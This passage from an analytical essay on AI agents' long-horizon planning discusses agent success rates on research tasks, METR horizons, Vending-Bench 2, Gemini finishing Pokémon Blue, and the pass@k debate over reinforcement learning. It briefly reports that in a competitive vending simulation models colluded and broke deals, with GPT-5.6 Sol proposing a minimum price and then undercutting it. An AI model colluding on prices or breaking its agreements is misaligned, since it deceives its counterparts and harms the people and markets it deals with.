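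Horizons on well-defined tasks also overstate what agents do in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed real research tasks at the company without help. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If these estimates are right, the agents' 50% horizon on this work was below about four hours in October. Success also varied widely with the type of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

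METR has since added harder tests. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results on tasks relevant to AI research. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

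Designing a test takes more planning than many software tasks because the model has to choose what is worth doing, and no program can check that choice. The weaker results on such work suggest that feedback from programs contributes a good deal to the long horizons on software tasks, but the two kinds of task also differ in other ways. Running the same tasks with and without the feedback would isolate its effect better.

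### Running a business and finishing a game

Some tests require a model to keep making sensible choices for much longer. In Vending-Bench 2, from Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It sets prices, restocks the machine and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a history of many millions of tokens. The headline score is the average of five runs.

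The harness gives the model considerable help. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent starts with $500 and a context of 69,000 tokens, which the harness trims automatically. The agent can write notes, set reminders, search the internet and send emails. Its sales and bank balance also give it constant feedback on its decisions. The plan counts as the model's own work, but the memory and feedback come largely from outside the model.

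*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) reported on a version in which three models ran competing machines. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy in the single-agent version could make roughly $63,000 in a year, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because competition changes what a machine can earn. The outcome also depended on how the models treated one another. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price by email and soon sold below it.

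A full context window doesn't seem to trigger failures in this kind of task. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), which introduced the original version of the task, Backlund and Petersson found that every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops that had little to do with the business. Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when a run failed and when its window filled up. However, once a window is full, old messages keep dropping out, so lost information could still contribute to a failure much later.

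A Pokémon player needs many hours to cross a large map, solve puzzles and build a team. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*. An independent developer built the harness, which read map information from the game's memory and gave it to the model as text. Separate calls to Gemini, with their own instructions, found routes and solved boulder-pushing puzzles.

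When the context grew far beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans, even though the context was still well short of the model's limit of about a million tokens. False information about the game also got into the agent's goals and summaries, and it could take a long time to correct.

Another reason completing a famous game is weak evidence of planning is that the model may have learned the overall plan in training and only had to work out the details. The web has many complete walkthroughs of *Pokémon Blue*, for example. An experimenter could make the remembered plan useless by changing which item opens which door, or by using a new game. The model would still get feedback, because the game shows the result of every button press.

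### What reinforcement learning adds

Every model in these long tests had further training after pretraining. Readers can miss this when a model is called "pretrained", because people also use that word for any finished model they haven't trained themselves. The record of help each model received should also include this further training.

How much that training adds is in dispute. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared pretrained models with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning. They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

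pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The versions trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the pretrained versions caught up and often overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. The study concluded that reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of solutions that the pretrained model could already produce, and that it can make other solutions rarer.

For example, a pretrained model might have a 2% chance of solving each of two problems, while the trained version has an 80% chance of solving the first and no chance of solving the second.

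| Attempts | Pretrained model, average | Trained version, average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 40% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 50% |

One objection is that a model may reach the right answer through bad reasoning, especially over hundreds of attempts at a question with a short numerical answer. Yue and colleagues read some of the reasoning themselves and found valid solutions to most of the hard problems they checked. The objection is weak for plans of many steps, because random choices rarely produce a valid plan.

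*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence against the conclusion itself. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, on problems that included logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model had failed on every attempt. But the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning would add to a model that had only been pretrained.

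Two of the 2026 studies described earlier help narrow the disagreement. In Xin's test, a purely pretrained model tracked swaps almost perfectly in writing, so it didn't need further training to carry out a supplied procedure. In *The Depth Ceiling*, models learned nothing when training started with branches that were too long, which fits the idea that reinforcement learning needs some initial success to build on. But the models that did learn could handle longer branches than they had practised on.

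For long tasks, making an existing solution more likely can matter as much as finding a new one. Suppose a task has 20 stages and the pretrained model gets each one right half the time, so it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the chance at each stage to 95%, the model completes the task in 36% of attempts. In a test with 256 attempts, the pretrained model would almost certainly fail every time and appear unable to do the task, even though training only made it more reliable at stages it could already complete.

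Pass@k also relies on something outside the model to pick out the right attempt. In planning, that would be a validator, which belongs under checking in the record. A pretrained model that writes one valid plan in 256 attempts hasn't solved the problem unless it can also tell which plan is valid.

### What would count for a model that has only been pretrained

No published study appears to have tested long-horizon planning by a purely pretrained model that rewrites its own prompt. Xin's swaps come close in some ways, but every step was given in the problem and all the working fit in one context window. A convincing test would have to combine several things that researchers have so far tried only separately.

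The developer should have released the model's weights from before any instruction training or reinforcement learning, along with an account of the pretraining data. Developers now often include synthetic text and worked reasoning in pretraining data. Qwen3's pretraining had a stage with extra material of this kind, so even the pretrained version may have been trained on a lot of text that looks like a thinking model's output.

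The prompt could contain a few worked examples from other kinds of problem, showing someone searching, writing notes and continuing from them. It shouldn't contain a strategy for the test problem. The seven-block task would be suitable, with new rules each time, provided the problems are hard enough that the search normally fills the window several times. The harness should only copy text. The model should get one run per problem and decide when its plan is finished, and a validator can then score that plan.

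The experimenter also needs to know how many of the problems are easy. A short program that makes random legal moves should solve almost none of them, and so should one that puts every block on the table and then builds the goal. Running the further-trained version of the same model with the same prompt would show how much of that version's ability the pretrained model already had. If the pretrained model solved 50 of 100 such problems, its true success rate would probably lie between 40% and 60%, which would be strong evidence that it can plan.

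A low score would be harder to interpret. Pretrained models often drift from a format or invent a new problem, and either can ruin a run for reasons that have little to do with planning. If the model writes usable notes 90% of the time, it gets through 20 rewrites in only 12% of runs. The experimenter could restart failed runs from correct notes and see whether the model then chooses good moves. If it does, the original runs failed because of the note-writing.
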